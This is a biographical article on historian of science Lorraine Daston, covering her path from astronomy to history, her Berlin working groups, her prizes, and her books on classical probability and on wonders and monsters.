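# Lorraine Daston: career and work of a historian of science

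## How did Lorraine Daston become a historian of science?

Lorraine Daston (born 1951) is an American historian of science. She directed a department of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin from 1995 to 2019, and she teaches in the Committee on Social Thought at the University of Chicago. Historians of science study how scientific ideas, practices and institutions arose and changed. In an interview with Gross (2020), *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, Daston placed the field between the natural sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. Many historians of science trained as scientists, but they use historical methods.

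Daston studies rationality, and her kind of work is usually called historical epistemology. Epistemology is the philosophical theory of knowledge, and historical epistemologists study how its basic categories, such as fact, proof or objectivity, arose and changed.

Probability is an example. In traditional logic a statement is either true or false, but probability theory puts a scale between the two. A mathematician today writes 0 for an impossible event, 1 for a certain one, and perhaps 0.7 for rain tomorrow. The scale is now familiar from weather forecasts, but Western philosophers did without one for millennia, and Daston told Gross that its arrival was "a gobsmacking upheaval". She asks how such a category became thinkable, and how it then became so familiar that people can no longer imagine thinking without it. To answer the second question, a historian has to explain how intuitions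 form, because Daston believes that people do their best reasoning half-consciously.

Daston has never much liked the label "historical epistemology". She told Bycroft (2017), in *Ideals and Practices of Rationality*, that the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, whose work inspired her, considers it an abomination that sounds like a bad translation from German. A related French tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Gaston Bachelard, also uses nearly the same words. Daston calls her work "the history of the self-evident", which at least makes clear which topics qualify, namely categories that people cannot now imagine being without but that have a history.

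### From astronomy to history

Daston went to university to become an astronomer. Her parents, of Greek descent, had christened her Urania, after the muse of astronomy. She told Bycroft that she had felt "predestined for the stars", which she now regards as a childish fantasy. She was born in Michigan and grew up in Massachusetts, North Carolina and Maryland, according to Harvard GSAS's *Lorraine Daston* (2025), a medal citation from Harvard's graduate school. The citation lists her in the Class of 1973 at Radcliffe, the women's college whose students attended Harvard's courses.

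In her first year, Daston took an introductory course in the history of astronomy with Owen Gingerich, an astronomer and historian of science. To teach Newton's third law, that every action has an equal reaction, Gingerich roared into class on a small cart. He mixed his astrophysics with stories about Kepler, Tycho Brahe, Newton and Halley, and Daston came away thinking that the history of science was an active field. Harvard had no undergraduate degree in the subject, but it offered a combined programme called History and Science, in which students did some of each. Daston told Bycroft it was a "perfect refuge" for people who could not make up their minds. During her studies, she moved from astronomy to mathematics.

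She then won a fellowship to study the philosophy of science at Cambridge. She had in mind the philosophy of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century German thinker who held in his *Monadology* that the world consists of simple, mind-like substances. But British and American philosophers of science were doing something else, and she joked to Bycroft that Leibniz's sort of speculation had "migrated into science fiction". She also found that she was by temperament an empiricist, who wanted evidence about particular cases. So she returned to history, and to Harvard for a doctorate.

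Daston described her route into the field to the American Historical Association (2022) as "a zigzag path", and she thinks it is typical of her profession. Few universities have programmes in the history of science, so almost nobody starts university intending to enter it. People come from physics, philosophy, history or sociology, and Daston believes this makes the field richer.

Sources differ on the dates of these years. Most biographies put her Harvard degree in 1973, while the American Historical Association gives 1974. The earlier date fits her memory of first-year protests over the bombing of Cambodia, which almost closed the university in 1970. The Cambridge diploma is harder to date. The Max Planck Society's *Curriculum Vitae* and the Collège de France's *Short Biography* (2009) give 1974, while Academia Europaea's *Lorraine Jenifer Daston* (2025) gives 1975. *Professor Lorraine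 Daston*, from Darwin College, her Cambridge college, gives 1973, probably because it lists the year of entry. The best evidence is Daston's own essay review, *The History of Emergences* (Daston, 2007), which places the spring of 1975 in her first year of graduate school. That leaves 1973–74 for Cambridge and makes 1974 the likelier year for the diploma, although the university may have conferred it later.

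### The field she entered

In the early 1970s, American historians of science were still working out the consequences of a teaching programme that James Bryant Conant had founded in the 1940s. Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard, had helped to run the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. He came back from the war convinced that democracy would turn into technocracy, the rule of technical experts, unless future leaders understood some science. Daston remarked to Loncar (2022), in *Does Science Need History?*, that Conant always meant Harvard students when he spoke of future leaders.

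Conant's solution was to teach them history. A future senator or company president could follow Robert Boyle's experiments on air pressure in the 1660s, but not atomic physics. The course took students through historical cases, which Conant also published as a book. The plan rested on the assumption that science works in much the same way at all times, so a student who understood Boyle would also understand something about the physicists at Los Alamos. Daston recalled taking the course, by then called Nat Sci 9.

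Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, had been a teaching assistant in the course and had developed some of its units, but he later undermined its main assumption. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists work within paradigms, which are the theories, model problems and standards that a community shares for a time. When one paradigm replaces another, the standards change too, so there is no neutral way to compare the two. Kuhn called such paradigms incommensurable. If he was right, a student who masters Boyle's experiments learns how people did science in the 1660s but cannot simply apply the lesson to the nuclear age. Daston described the argument to Bycroft as an explosion, both for the discipline and for Conant's idea of its purpose.

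Kuhn also changed how historians worked. He wanted them to reconstruct the reasoning that had made Aristotle's account of falling bodies, for example, sensible to an intelligent person at the time. Judging the account by modern physics would reveal only a mistake. Daston told Loncar that Kuhn's approach made her field genuinely historical but lost it most of its scientific readers. Those readers had hoped to learn why their present theories were the only reasonable ones, and historians no longer offered that explanation.

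Politics intensified these disputes, because many of those who wanted a more sociological history of science also wanted social reform. The new social historians likewise wrote about the working class partly out of political conviction. In Edinburgh, a group of sociologists developed the Strong Programme, which explains accepted scientific beliefs by the same kinds of social causes as rejected ones. Kuhn's work had helped make theirs possible, but according to Daston, he was horrified by the result. She felt the excitement of those years, but a philosopher's book set the direction of her own work.

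### A book for the babysitter

Daston had written a thesis at Cambridge on projective geometry, the branch of mathematics that deals with the properties a figure keeps when it is projected onto another surface, as in a perspective drawing. She intended to write its history for her doctorate. In the spring of 1975, she stopped at the table of new books in Harvard's Widener Library and picked up Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* because it was the right length to read while babysitting that night. She read it from cover to cover while the baby slept, and she never returned to projective geometry.

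The way Hacking posed his problem gripped Daston. He looked for a break in the history of ideas, whereas historians of science learn to look for continuity by tracing who anticipated whom and which idea grew out of which. On his account, there was no concept of probability before 1654, when the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about games of chance, and he tried to work out what had to be in place before anyone could think of one. Daston told Bycroft that this gave her a way to pursue her philosophical interests "while thoroughly historicising them". She also had a personal reason, as she explained to Gross. Universities were then beginning to grade everything with point averages and citation counts, and as a student she was subject to these attempts to turn judgment into numbers.

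Specialists have since criticised Hacking heavily, often by pointing to anticipations of parts of probability theory. Daston regards these objections as secondary. She argued to Bycroft that Hacking asked a new kind of question, and that scholars are still asking it even where they answer it differently. This is a fair defence of the book's influence, but it does less to support Hacking's claim of a sudden break in the 1650s, which the anticipations call into doubt. That suddenness was a large part of what had excited Daston.

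Hacking had studied the concept of probability in general, and Daston took up the narrower subject of its mathematical theory. The early mathematics was very simple and people had gambled since antiquity, so it was puzzling that nobody had worked out the theory sooner. She looked for an explanation in how mathematicians used the theory, which she read as an attempt to turn the judgment of reasonable people into a calculation. I. Bernard Cohen and Erwin N. Hiebert advised her dissertation, *The Reasonable Calculus: Classical Probability Theory 1650–1840*, and she received her doctorate in 1979.

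Daston also met two future co-authors at Harvard. She had met Katharine Park, later a historian of the Middle Ages, when both were undergraduates at Radcliffe. Peter Galison, later a historian of modern physics, first knew her as the graduate student who graded his senior thesis. The three talked a great deal, partly, Daston admitted to Bycroft, because they were "desperately trying to avoid writing our dissertations". The topics that interested them spanned the periods in which each had trained, and none of them could have covered one alone. Daston and Park did not realise at first how risky joint work was for young scholars, whom universities judge on what they write individually. They continued it on the side for years.

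### The year in Bielefeld

She came to see collaboration as respectable in 1982–83, when she was an assistant professor at Harvard and joined a research group on "The Probabilistic Revolution" at the Center for Interdisciplinary Research in Bielefeld, West Germany. Lorenz Krüger led the group. He had taken a doctorate in physics before becoming a professor of philosophy, according to the short biography in Krüger (1988), *Wahrheit in der Zeit*. Daston names Hacking and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, both then at Stanford, as his fellow organisers.

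The historian Theodore Porter, another member, explained in Shells and Pebbles' *On Hacking’s Emergence of Probability* (2016) that Krüger based the project, a year of research on the period from 1800 to 1950, on a combination of Hacking's book on probability and Kuhn's book on revolutions. Porter remembers about twenty scholars in residence and even more visitors, while Daston estimates that there were twenty to twenty-five members. They came from many disciplines. Daston recalls an opening conference at which everyone presented a project. This was very likely the workshop at the center on 16–20 September 1982, from which the bibliography IsisCB lists a volume. After that, the group met every week.

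Porter got in "just under the wire" as the youngest. Daston already knew his writing, because Princeton had asked her to be an external reader of his dissertation on nineteenth-century statistics. She wrote in *Ted's Numbers*, a book of tributes that Wise, Morgan and colleagues edited for Porter's retirement, that she was only a few years past her own doctorate and hardly an authority, but there were very few people to ask.

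Daston remembers somebody suggesting that the group keep minutes of its discussions. She, Porter and the economic historian Mary Morgan, the three youngest, looked at one another, each certain that the chore would fall to one of them. Hacking, whom Daston remembers as the most senior person in the room, said that he would do it and that they would take turns afterwards. She told Bycroft that this act established an "absolutely egalitarian intellectual community", which she considers a precondition for such joint work. This is one participant's account, given more than thirty years later, and it cannot establish how equal the group was for the rest of the year, but it does show what she took away from Bielefeld. She later used the project as the model for her working groups in Berlin.

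Daston credits the force of the three organisers' personalities with turning the project into a joint enterprise, which it had not been at first. The resulting books reflect that change. *The Probabilistic Revolution* appeared in 1987 in two volumes. Krüger, Daston and Michael Heidelberger edited the first, on ideas in history; Krüger, Morgan and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer edited the second, on ideas in the sciences. *The Empire of Chance* followed two years later as a single continuous book by six authors: Gigerenzer, Zeno Swijtink, Porter, Daston, John Beatty and Krüger. They traced the spread of statistics into medical diagnosis, courtrooms and baseball. Daston and Porter wrote the chapter on everyday life together one summer in Freiburg, where their co-authors persuaded them, with difficulty, to give up the subheading "Insult to Injury".

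Porter also worked in Bielefeld on his first book, *The Rise of Statistical Thinking*, published in 1986. French scholars of statistics came to speak of a "Bielefeld group". In *Ted's Numbers*, the historian Morgane Labbé recalls that Alain Desrosières, the leading French historian of statistics, was always ready to point out how much the group had contributed.

### Posts before Berlin

Daston met Gigerenzer in Bielefeld and later married him, and the need to fit two academic careers together shaped the moves that followed. Her posts up to the Berlin appointment were these:

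| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1980 | Columbia University | Fellow, Society of Fellows |
| 1980–1983 | Harvard University | Assistant professor |
| 1983–1986 | Princeton University | Assistant professor |
| 1986–1990 | Brandeis University | Associate professor, Dibner Chair for the History of Science |
| 1990–1992 | University of Göttingen | Professor and director of the Institute for the History of Science |
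| 1992–1997 | University of Chicago | Professor |

The Columbia dates come from SOF/Heyman's *Lorraine Daston*, the page of the fellowship programme itself, and the others from the Max Planck Society.

While at Brandeis, she spent the academic year 1987–88 at the Wissenschaftskolleg, Berlin's institute for advanced study, where Krüger was also a fellow. The programme in the Wissenschaftskolleg's *Lorraine J. Daston, Ph.D* includes her July 1988 evening talk on the history of objectivity, the subject of the book she published with Galison nineteen years later.

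Daston likes to tell a story about a talk she gave at the Academy of Sciences in Göttingen. The academy's president was a classical philologist, a scholar of Greek and Latin texts, and its vice president was an experimental physicist. Someone explained to her afterwards that this was the proper order, because philology is harder than physics. The German word for science, *Wissenschaft*, still covers every organised form of knowledge, and she told Loncar that the English word once did too.

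The end date of Daston's Chicago professorship is less certain than the table suggests. The Max Planck Society gives 1997 but has her as a director in Berlin from 1995, an overlap of two years. Academia Europaea's *Lorraine Jenifer Daston* shows the same overlap and also lists her as a research associate in Chicago's history department from 1997. Harvard's citation only places Chicago before Berlin. It is unclear from these sources whether she was still teaching in Chicago between 1995 and 1997, was on leave, or held the title while working in Germany. The natural place to check this, and the year of her Cambridge diploma, is the curriculum vitae that Doniger, Galison and Neiman included in *What Reason Promises* (2016).

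## What did she do as a director in Berlin, and since?

Daston directed a research department for 24 years at the Max Planck Society, a German organisation with more than 80 institutes in the sciences and humanities, according to The Conversation's *Max Planck Institute for the History of Science*. Public money pays for most of the society's work. Her department ran no degree courses. Universities appoint professors to teach as well as do research, but the society appoints directors mainly for their research, and each director builds a department around their own questions. Daston warned Bycroft not to generalise from her department even to the rest of her institute, because her fellow directors worked differently.

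### A new institute

The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (MPIWG, after its German initials) opened in March 1994. According to the institute's *First Annual Report 1994*, the Max Planck Society had planned a board of three: Daston, the historian of physics Jürgen Renn, and Lorenz Krüger, the philosopher who had led the Bielefeld group. Krüger was too ill to take up his post, though he helped plan the institute until his death that September. Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of the life sciences, later became the third director.

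Renn started at once, while Daston joined as an external member in September 1994 and took over her department in July 1995. The annual report and the institute's *Research Report 1998–1999* both give 1995 as the end of her Chicago professorship, which is evidence against the later date of 1997. Katharine Park was in Berlin in the early days to work with Daston on their book about wonders. She told Harvard GSAS that they had to find their way around a city still full of rubble from the Wall.

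The founders wanted to study notions such as number, force and experiment across several sciences. Daston explained that in her version, the group would ask what counted as a fact in the laboratories of nineteenth-century physiologists, where statistical, experimental and observational kinds of fact competed. In more ordinary history of science, a historian might ask how those physiologists established a particular fact.

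Daston's first full-time researcher, Annette Vogt, surveyed the women scientists who worked between 1899 and 1945 at Berlin's university and in the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, the forerunner of the Max Planck Society. Most of them had disappeared from the histories of their disciplines. The survey was part of Daston's project on objectivity. In one common sense, an objective view does not depend on who holds it, and Vogt wanted to know how far a scientific career had depended on being a man.

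Daston named her department "Ideals and Practices of Rationality" because she thought historians should study ideals and practices together. For example, they should read what philosophers wrote about evidence and look at how scientists made and used their pictures. According to the institute's report for 2006–2007, historians must also compare periods, cultures and disciplines. Few historians know enough to make such comparisons alone, so the department relied heavily on groups.

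About twenty-five scholars were in residence at any time, from doctoral students to senior visitors. They discussed unfinished work at a regular colloquium. Everyone read the paper in advance, and authors could write in English, French or German.

### How a working group made a book

Daston wanted the institute to do what universities could not, but young scholars still needed publications under their own names. Without them, she told Bycroft, "their goose is cooked". So she divided each project into an umbra and a penumbra, named after the dark centre of a shadow and its paler edge. The umbra was a core group that wrote a joint book. The penumbra consisted of scholars, many of them recent PhDs, who worked on related subjects and published alone. The two groups had a lot of informal contact.

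A group began with a topic, sometimes one that an earlier group had raised. If Daston was not sure the topic would work, she could hold an exploratory workshop first, as she and the Princeton historian Michael Gordin did for Cold War rationality. Before the group met, members sent drafts to the organisers, who compiled them into a single reader.

Each paper had at least two commentators. One worked near the author's field and could vet the paper as an expert. The other worked far from it and had to say whether an outsider could follow the paper, for instance whether a classicist could make sense of one on nineteenth-century statistics. Every member commented on two or three papers, so they had all refereed part of the book before they arrived.

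The meetings therefore had little of the usual conference routine of reading papers aloud and taking questions. Members went straight to discussing the drafts, rewrote them, and came back to discuss them again, three or four times in all. Daston estimated that each volume took five years of work, and admitted that the result might look like any other edited book.

Like other editors, Daston found it hard to get people to deliver their work. She thought members met their deadlines because they knew they would soon be sitting around a table with the others. After they went home, she imagined herself as "a gigantic mosquito" buzzing in their ears.

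Daston doubted that universities could copy the umbra. Most funders want a steady flow of results, while the Max Planck Society can support a project for years before a book appears. The penumbra was closer to normal university research, but its members had few distractions, and she wondered whether universities could still offer even that.

When she retired, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science counted 22 collective volumes from her department, including special issues of journals. It said the groups had six to eighteen scholars each.

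### A history of observation

One of these groups wrote a history of scientific observation. It followed a group that Gianna Pomata and Nancy Siraisi organised in 2003 on *historia*, an early modern term for the detailed description of particular things.

Historians had written at length about experiment, but hardly anyone had treated observation as a subject in its own right. In *Histories of Scientific Observation*, a short introduction to the group's book, Daston (2011) explained that observation seemed too basic and obvious to have a history. Yet scientific observers need long training to handle instruments, take notes, draw, and describe what they see in a form other people can use.

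The reasons for these habits have also changed, even where the habits themselves have lasted. The institute's 2004–2005 report gives the example of repeating an observation. Eighteenth-century naturalists recommended it because they thought attention was narrow and would pick out different features each time, whereas twentieth-century philosophers of science recommended it to guard against error and fraud.

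Fifteen scholars held the first meeting in Berlin on 27–29 June 2006, and two more joined later. The members included Park and Pomata, as well as Theodore Porter and Mary Morgan from the Bielefeld group. Their four scheduled meetings, the last in November 2008, totaled eleven days. Twelve of the seventeen members, including Daston, also spent time in the department as resident scholars. A university could easily afford the meetings, but few could pay for those stays.

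Meanwhile, research outside the department's main projects varied widely. Susanne Pickert, a doctoral student, studied how medieval pilgrims to the Holy Land described what they saw and persuaded readers to trust them. Christelle Gramaglia, also a doctoral student, studied how scientists in France and Germany use living organisms to detect water pollution. Papers at a 2007 conference on lay observers ranged from weather reporting by telegraph in Kansas to earthquake prediction in Communist China.

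The original plan was for Pomata, Park and Daston to write one long introduction to the book, covering the thirteenth century onward, and for the manuscript to be ready for the press in 2009. *Histories of Scientific Observation* came out in 2011, five years after the first meeting, edited by Daston and Elizabeth Lunbeck, a historian of psychiatry. The introduction had become three essays, with Park covering the years 500 to 1500, Pomata about 1500 to 1650, and Daston 1600 to 1800. The book also has fourteen case studies, on subjects from seaweed and X-rays to household budgets.

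The three essays trace observation from the lore of sailors and shepherds to a practice on which all the empirical sciences depend. In her essay on the Enlightenment, Daston holds that observation had more prestige in that period than at any time before or since. In the nineteenth century, writers such as the philosopher Auguste Comte and the physiologist Claude Bernard began to contrast "active" experiment with "passive" observation, although working scientists constantly blurred the distinction.

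### From observations to archives

The work on observation led to Daston's next large project. Observations are of little use unless they are kept, and some sciences need very old ones. She told Bycroft that a NASA catalogue of lunar eclipses includes observations from ancient Babylonia. From 2010 to 2015 the department studied the "sciences of the archive", its term for disciplines that depend on collections of things such as fossils, star photographs or inscriptions. It found that astronomers and classical scholars took notes and filed and retrieved material in much the same way, often because they had learned from one another. Daston edited the resulting volume, *Science in the Archives* (2017).

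Her earlier collections include *Biographies of Scientific Objects* (2000) and *Things That Talk* (2004), which is about objects in art and science. She edited *The Moral Authority of Nature* (2004) with the historian Fernando Vidal, and *Natural Law and Laws of Nature in Early Modern Europe* (2008) with the legal historian Michael Stolleis. The six members of the Cold War group co-wrote *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013).

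Scholars other than Daston led some of the groups. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Research Report 2010–2012*, Gregg Mitman and Kelley Wilder organised one on photographs and films as documents. Vidal and Nélia Dias organised another on endangerment, an idea that people now apply to languages and buildings as well as to species.

Colleagues speak very warmly of Daston as a director, though mostly on occasions that call for praise. Peter Galison told Harvard GSAS that she never tries to make young scholars copy her, and that she helped hundreds of visitors carry out their own projects. Park said that she had "a genius for improvisation", and Lunbeck praised her energy for "productive disagreement". All three have written or edited books with her, and they were speaking for a medal citation. Many of the individual projects in the department's reports are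 far from anything Daston has written about, which supports Galison's point that visitors carried out their own projects.

### After the directorship

Daston retired as director in 2019. At a celebration on 21 June, current and former members of the department gave her the book *Surprise: 107 Variations on the Unexpected*. She stayed at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science as director emerita. The institute now has two departments, according to its website. Etienne Benson, who helped organise Daston's project on archives, directs one of them.

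She also kept her post in Chicago, where she has taught since 2005, according to the Max Planck Society's *Balzan Prize 2024 for Lorraine Daston* (2024). She is a regular part-time visiting professor in the Committee on Social Thought, a small doctoral programme that dates from 1941. Its students work across philosophy, literature, history and politics. The seminars listed on her institute profile include one on human resistance to the gods and another on origin stories in religion and science.

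Daston is a Permanent Fellow of Berlin's Wissenschaftskolleg, where she had earlier spent a year. She gave a colloquium there in March 2023 on diversity as a value. She argued that until a few decades ago people valued diversity mainly in art and nature, whereas universities, companies and governments now treat it as a moral and political good. She thinks its long history as an aesthetic and economic value helps explain how it rose so fast.

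Her current book project, *Thinking with Natural Disasters*, grew out of her 2024 Terry Lectures at Yale. All cultures have protected themselves against misfortune, with dikes or quarantine for example, but the modern world relies above all on insurance. Insurance companies buy cover from reinsurers, who therefore bear much of the cost when a hurricane hits a city. Daston explains in her project description for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin that climate change has made such disasters more frequent and more intense, and that growing cities have made them more expensive. She believes that reinsurers are quietly rethinking risk as a result, including the risks of their own investments. The project returns her to the calculation of chances, which she studied at the start of her career.

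Besides two books, *Rules* (2022) and *Rivals* (2023), she has written for general readers in magazines. She reviewed a biography of Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who reformed the naming of plants and animals, in the *London Review of Books* in 2024. She wrote for the online magazine *Aeon* about discretion in 2023 and, with the historian Peter Harrison, about the mutual indifference of scientists and historians in 2024.

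### Honors

The main prizes span 36 years.

| Year | Award | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Pfizer Prize | History of Science Society | *Classical Probability in the Enlightenment* |
| 1999 | Pfizer Prize | History of Science Society | *Wonders and the Order of Nature*, with Park |
| 2012 | Sarton Medal | History of Science Society | Lifetime scholarly achievement |
| 2018 | Dan David Prize | Dan David Foundation | Studies of how seemingly universal concepts, such as proof, have changed |
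| 2020 | Heineken Prize | Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences | Work in history |
| 2020 | Gerda Henkel Prize | Gerda Henkel Foundation | Internationally acclaimed research in the humanities |
| 2024 | Balzan Prize | International Balzan Foundation | Range and originality of her work, training of researchers, support for new projects |
| 2025 | Centennial Medal | Harvard's graduate school | Body of work, leadership of her field, mentoring |

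Daston accepted the Balzan Prize in Rome on 21 November 2024, though Academia Europaea dates it to 2025. She dates the first *International Cloud Atlas*, one of the subjects of *Rivals*, to 1897, but the International Balzan Foundation says in its speech of praise that the atlas began after the Second World War.

Germany admitted her to its Order of Merit in 2010, according to the Dan David Prize's *Prof. Lorraine Daston*. She belongs to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the American Philosophical Society, the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy and the International Academy of the History of Science, and is a corresponding member of the British Academy. She has honorary degrees from Princeton, the Hebrew University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. An older institute profile also lists the Schelling Prize, the Lichtenberg Medal and the Luhmann Prize, all German awards.

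### Betting on the future of science

The Balzan Prize is worth 750,000 Swiss francs, and winners must spend half of it on research with young scholars. In her *Acceptance Speech* in Rome, Daston (2024) called such scholars "the caffeine of the Republic of Letters". She also said that any prize to an individual really belongs to the collective, because no one can know enough alone.

She is spending the money on a project about how disciplines plan ahead. Astronomers, for example, have to choose between telescopes, and archaeologists have to decide whether to dig now or wait for better methods. Decision theorists often model uncertainty on a lottery, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, but Daston (2025) points out in *Science Imagines Its Future* that scientists who plan decades ahead know neither.

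Some of their collections have proved useful in ways that nobody could have predicted. In 1887 astronomers began the *Carte du Ciel*, a photographic map of the whole sky, and a century later their successors used the plates to detect dark matter. Others failed. Nineteenth-century anthropologists collected skulls for a science of human variation that is now discredited as racist, and in the mid-twentieth century their successors started a collection of dream motifs that produced nothing useful.

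Daston sees a paradox here, since a bet that succeeds does so through progress that nobody could foresee. This also makes planners hard to judge. The makers of the *Carte du Ciel* cannot be credited with foreseeing dark matter, and a sensible plan may fail because its funders lose interest. Daston still hopes that governments facing crises that last for generations can learn from how scientists organise such long projects, including their mistakes.

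She is directing the project with two historians of science, Erika Milam of Princeton and David Kaiser of MIT. In July 2026 the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Call for Applications* (2026) invited ten early-career scholars to two summer academies in Berlin, on 14–18 June 2027 and 26–30 June 2028. The fellows will present their own research, interview senior scientists about decisions they took part in, and help plan the second meeting. Unlike members of her old working groups, they will not have to write a book together. Daston thinks it is probably in their interest to publish wherever they like.

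## What do her books on probability, wonder and objectivity argue?

Daston's first book, *Classical Probability in the Enlightenment* (1988), grew out of her dissertation on the classical theory of probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who gave the theory its final form, called it "good sense reduced to a calculus". Daston uses this description to explain both what mathematicians did with the theory and how the mathematics developed.

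### Probability as good sense

Daston traces probability theory to its applications, the easiest of which were games of chance. Mathematicians from Leibniz to Laplace and his follower Siméon-Denis Poisson also tried to calculate how far to trust a witness, a verdict or a report of a miracle. She told Bycroft that they hoped to build "an engine of rationality" that would settle disputes automatically.

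She told Gross that two parts of the law gave the early mathematicians their ideas. The first was a system of graded proofs. Sixteenth-century jurists gave great weight to evidence that a suspect had left the scene of a murder with a bloody sword. They gave very little to a maid's testimony that her master had seemed agitated some hours later, because she depended on him and because agitation is only remotely connected to murder. They wrote these weights as fractions, although they had no scale for measuring them.

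The second was the aleatory contract, an agreement whose outcome depends on chance. The Church condemned lending at interest, but someone who lent a merchant money for a long voyage might lose all of it, and jurists counted taking that risk as a kind of work that deserved payment. They therefore needed a fair price for an uncertain return. Mathematicians proposed the expectation, found by multiplying each possible gain by its chance and adding the results. A ticket with one chance in ten of winning 50 ducats has an expectation, and so a fair price, of 5 ducats.

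Daston adds that Fermat, Leibniz and Pascal all had extensive experience of the law. Fermat was a magistrate in Toulouse and Leibniz had a doctorate in law, but it is harder to see how the claim applies to Pascal, who never trained as a lawyer.

The best test of her thesis is the St Petersburg game, where the mathematics conflicted with good sense. A player tosses a coin until it first lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss.

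| First heads on toss | Chance | Prize (ducats) | Chance × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 512 | 1/2 |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^(n−1) | 1/2 |

Each possible outcome adds half a ducat to the expectation, and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expectation is infinite. By the usual rule, a player should hand over everything they own to play once. But three games in four pay 2 ducats or less, and nobody sensible would stake much.

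Daniel Bernoulli proposed a solution in a 1738 paper, and the game is named after St Petersburg because the academy there published it. *On Specimen Theoriae Novae de Mensura Sortis of Daniel Bernoulli* (Modesti, 2024) treats the paper as a milestone in decision theory. Bernoulli kept the probabilities the same and changed how value is measured. A ducat matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so he assumed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to the person's wealth. If x is a person's wealth and u the benefit they get from it, then du = b·dx/x, where b is a constant, and adding up the small gains gives u = b·log x. Going from 1 ducat to 2 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

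The sum is now finite. For a player who owns nothing, the average benefit is b·log 2 × (0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …). The series in brackets adds up to 1, so the game is worth as much to that player as receiving 2 ducats for certain. It is worth about 3 ducats to someone who has 10, and about 6 to someone who has 1,000.

Bernoulli treated the sensible person's refusal as a fact that the theory had to match. Daston told Gross that mathematicians generally revised the theory when a result diverged from what reasonable people would conclude. Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus, a lawyer who had invented the problem, was unconvinced and wanted to know what price was just, whatever the money meant to the player. The disagreement fits Daston's account, because both men appealed to a reasonable person, Nicolaus to a fair judge and his cousin to a prudent merchant. It also exposes a weakness in the programme,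 since appeals to good sense could not settle it.

Daston gave Gross two reasons for turning the judgment of a small elite of reasonable men into mathematics when these men already judged so well. The first was that even they needed help in complicated cases, and judges in particular had to be consistent from one case to the next. The second, more important reason was that Enlightenment thinkers believed most people could not yet govern their own affairs and would have to learn how. The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and a leader in the early French Revolution, wanted schools to teach probability to every citizen, partly as protection against demagogues. He opposed learning multiplication tables by heart because he considered it merely mechanical.

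Insurers were slower to adopt probability theory than mathematicians had hoped. Parish registers supplied rough figures for births and deaths, but there were few other reliable statistics. Life insurance brokers also did not believe that deaths were regular enough to calculate. If they heard of a malaria outbreak in South Carolina, they wanted to be free to change their premiums. This complicates Daston's claim that the applications shaped the theory, since some applications existed mainly in the minds of mathematicians. But her claim is about what the mathematicians were trying to do, and their hopes are good evidence of that.

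The programme had collapsed by about 1840 because it depended on agreement about what reasonable people thought. Daston argues that the French Revolution and its aftermath destroyed that agreement. Critics such as John Stuart Mill attacked attempts to calculate the reliability of witnesses and juries, and mathematicians turned to statistics of whole populations, in which yearly totals of crimes and suicides, for example, stayed steady however unreasonable the individuals were. In the twentieth century, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reversed the old test by concluding that when people's judgments departed from probability theory, the people were wrong.

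Ivo Schneider, who reviewed the book in the *American Historical Review*, praised its independence from conventional approaches to the subject.

### Monsters and marvels

After writing about the classical probabilists, who wanted a calculus for ordinary life, Daston turned to very rare things in her next major book, *Wonders and the Order of Nature 1150–1750* (Daston and Park, 1998). She and Park studied wonder as a passion, along with the objects that aroused it, such as monsters, gems that shone in the dark and springs that turned things to stone. They wanted to know how European naturalists used both the passion and its objects to form a picture of nature and of themselves.

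Park was the medievalist and Daston the early modernist, but each chose texts she thought essential, and they read and discussed them together until they agreed on their categories. When one proposed an argument, the other made the strongest case against it. Daston described this to Bycroft as a "somewhat pugnacious pleasure".

Medieval philosophers recognised a class of things between the natural and the supernatural, which Daston and Park call the preternatural. Examples included magnets and stones that healed the sick. Such things were strange, but God did not have to suspend the usual course of nature to produce them. The literary historian Stephen Greenblatt, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, found this part especially persuasive.

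Thinkers disagreed about how to respond to wonders. Augustine, the early Christian theologian, thought that people should wonder at everything, because God had made it. He used the salamander and Mount Etna, which supposedly burned without being consumed, to persuade sceptics that bodies could burn forever in hell. His followers thought it ignorant not to wonder. Medieval followers of Aristotle thought that wonder was a sign of ignorance, and that a wise man should explain wonders until they ceased to be wonderful.

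Princes and wealthy townspeople filled cabinets (*Wunderkammern*) with stuffed crocodiles, carved ivory and shells mounted in silver. Many of these objects blurred the line between art and nature, and they brought their owners prestige. Daston and Park think the cabinets helped prepare the way for modern science by unsettling old categories, though Greenblatt notes that the cabinets seemed designed to produce awe rather than to answer questions.

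The two historians changed their minds about the history of monsters, which at the time meant people or animals born with severe malformations. In a 1981 article, they had described this history as progress, with people first fearing monsters as divine warnings, then enjoying them as marvels, and finally studying them as natural objects. Their later research did not fit this account, because some medieval writers had already given natural explanations and others in the late seventeenth century still read monsters as omens.

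*Wonders and the Order of Nature* describes three responses to monsters: horror at them as signs of God's anger, pleasure in them as nature's jokes, and repugnance at them as nature's mistakes. These responses "overlapped and coexisted during much of the early modern period" (Daston and Park 1998). By the 1670s, however, theologians had joined physicians and natural philosophers in rejecting omens, which they had come to see as politically and religiously dangerous.

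Learned people had intellectual reasons to distrust wonder as well. In an essay for The Point, Daston explains that Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted to reform the study of nature, collected strange facts to stop philosophers from studying only what usually happens. But he called wonder "broken knowledge" and thought it should start an inquiry and then give way to it. Rare and fleeting things were also hard to investigate.

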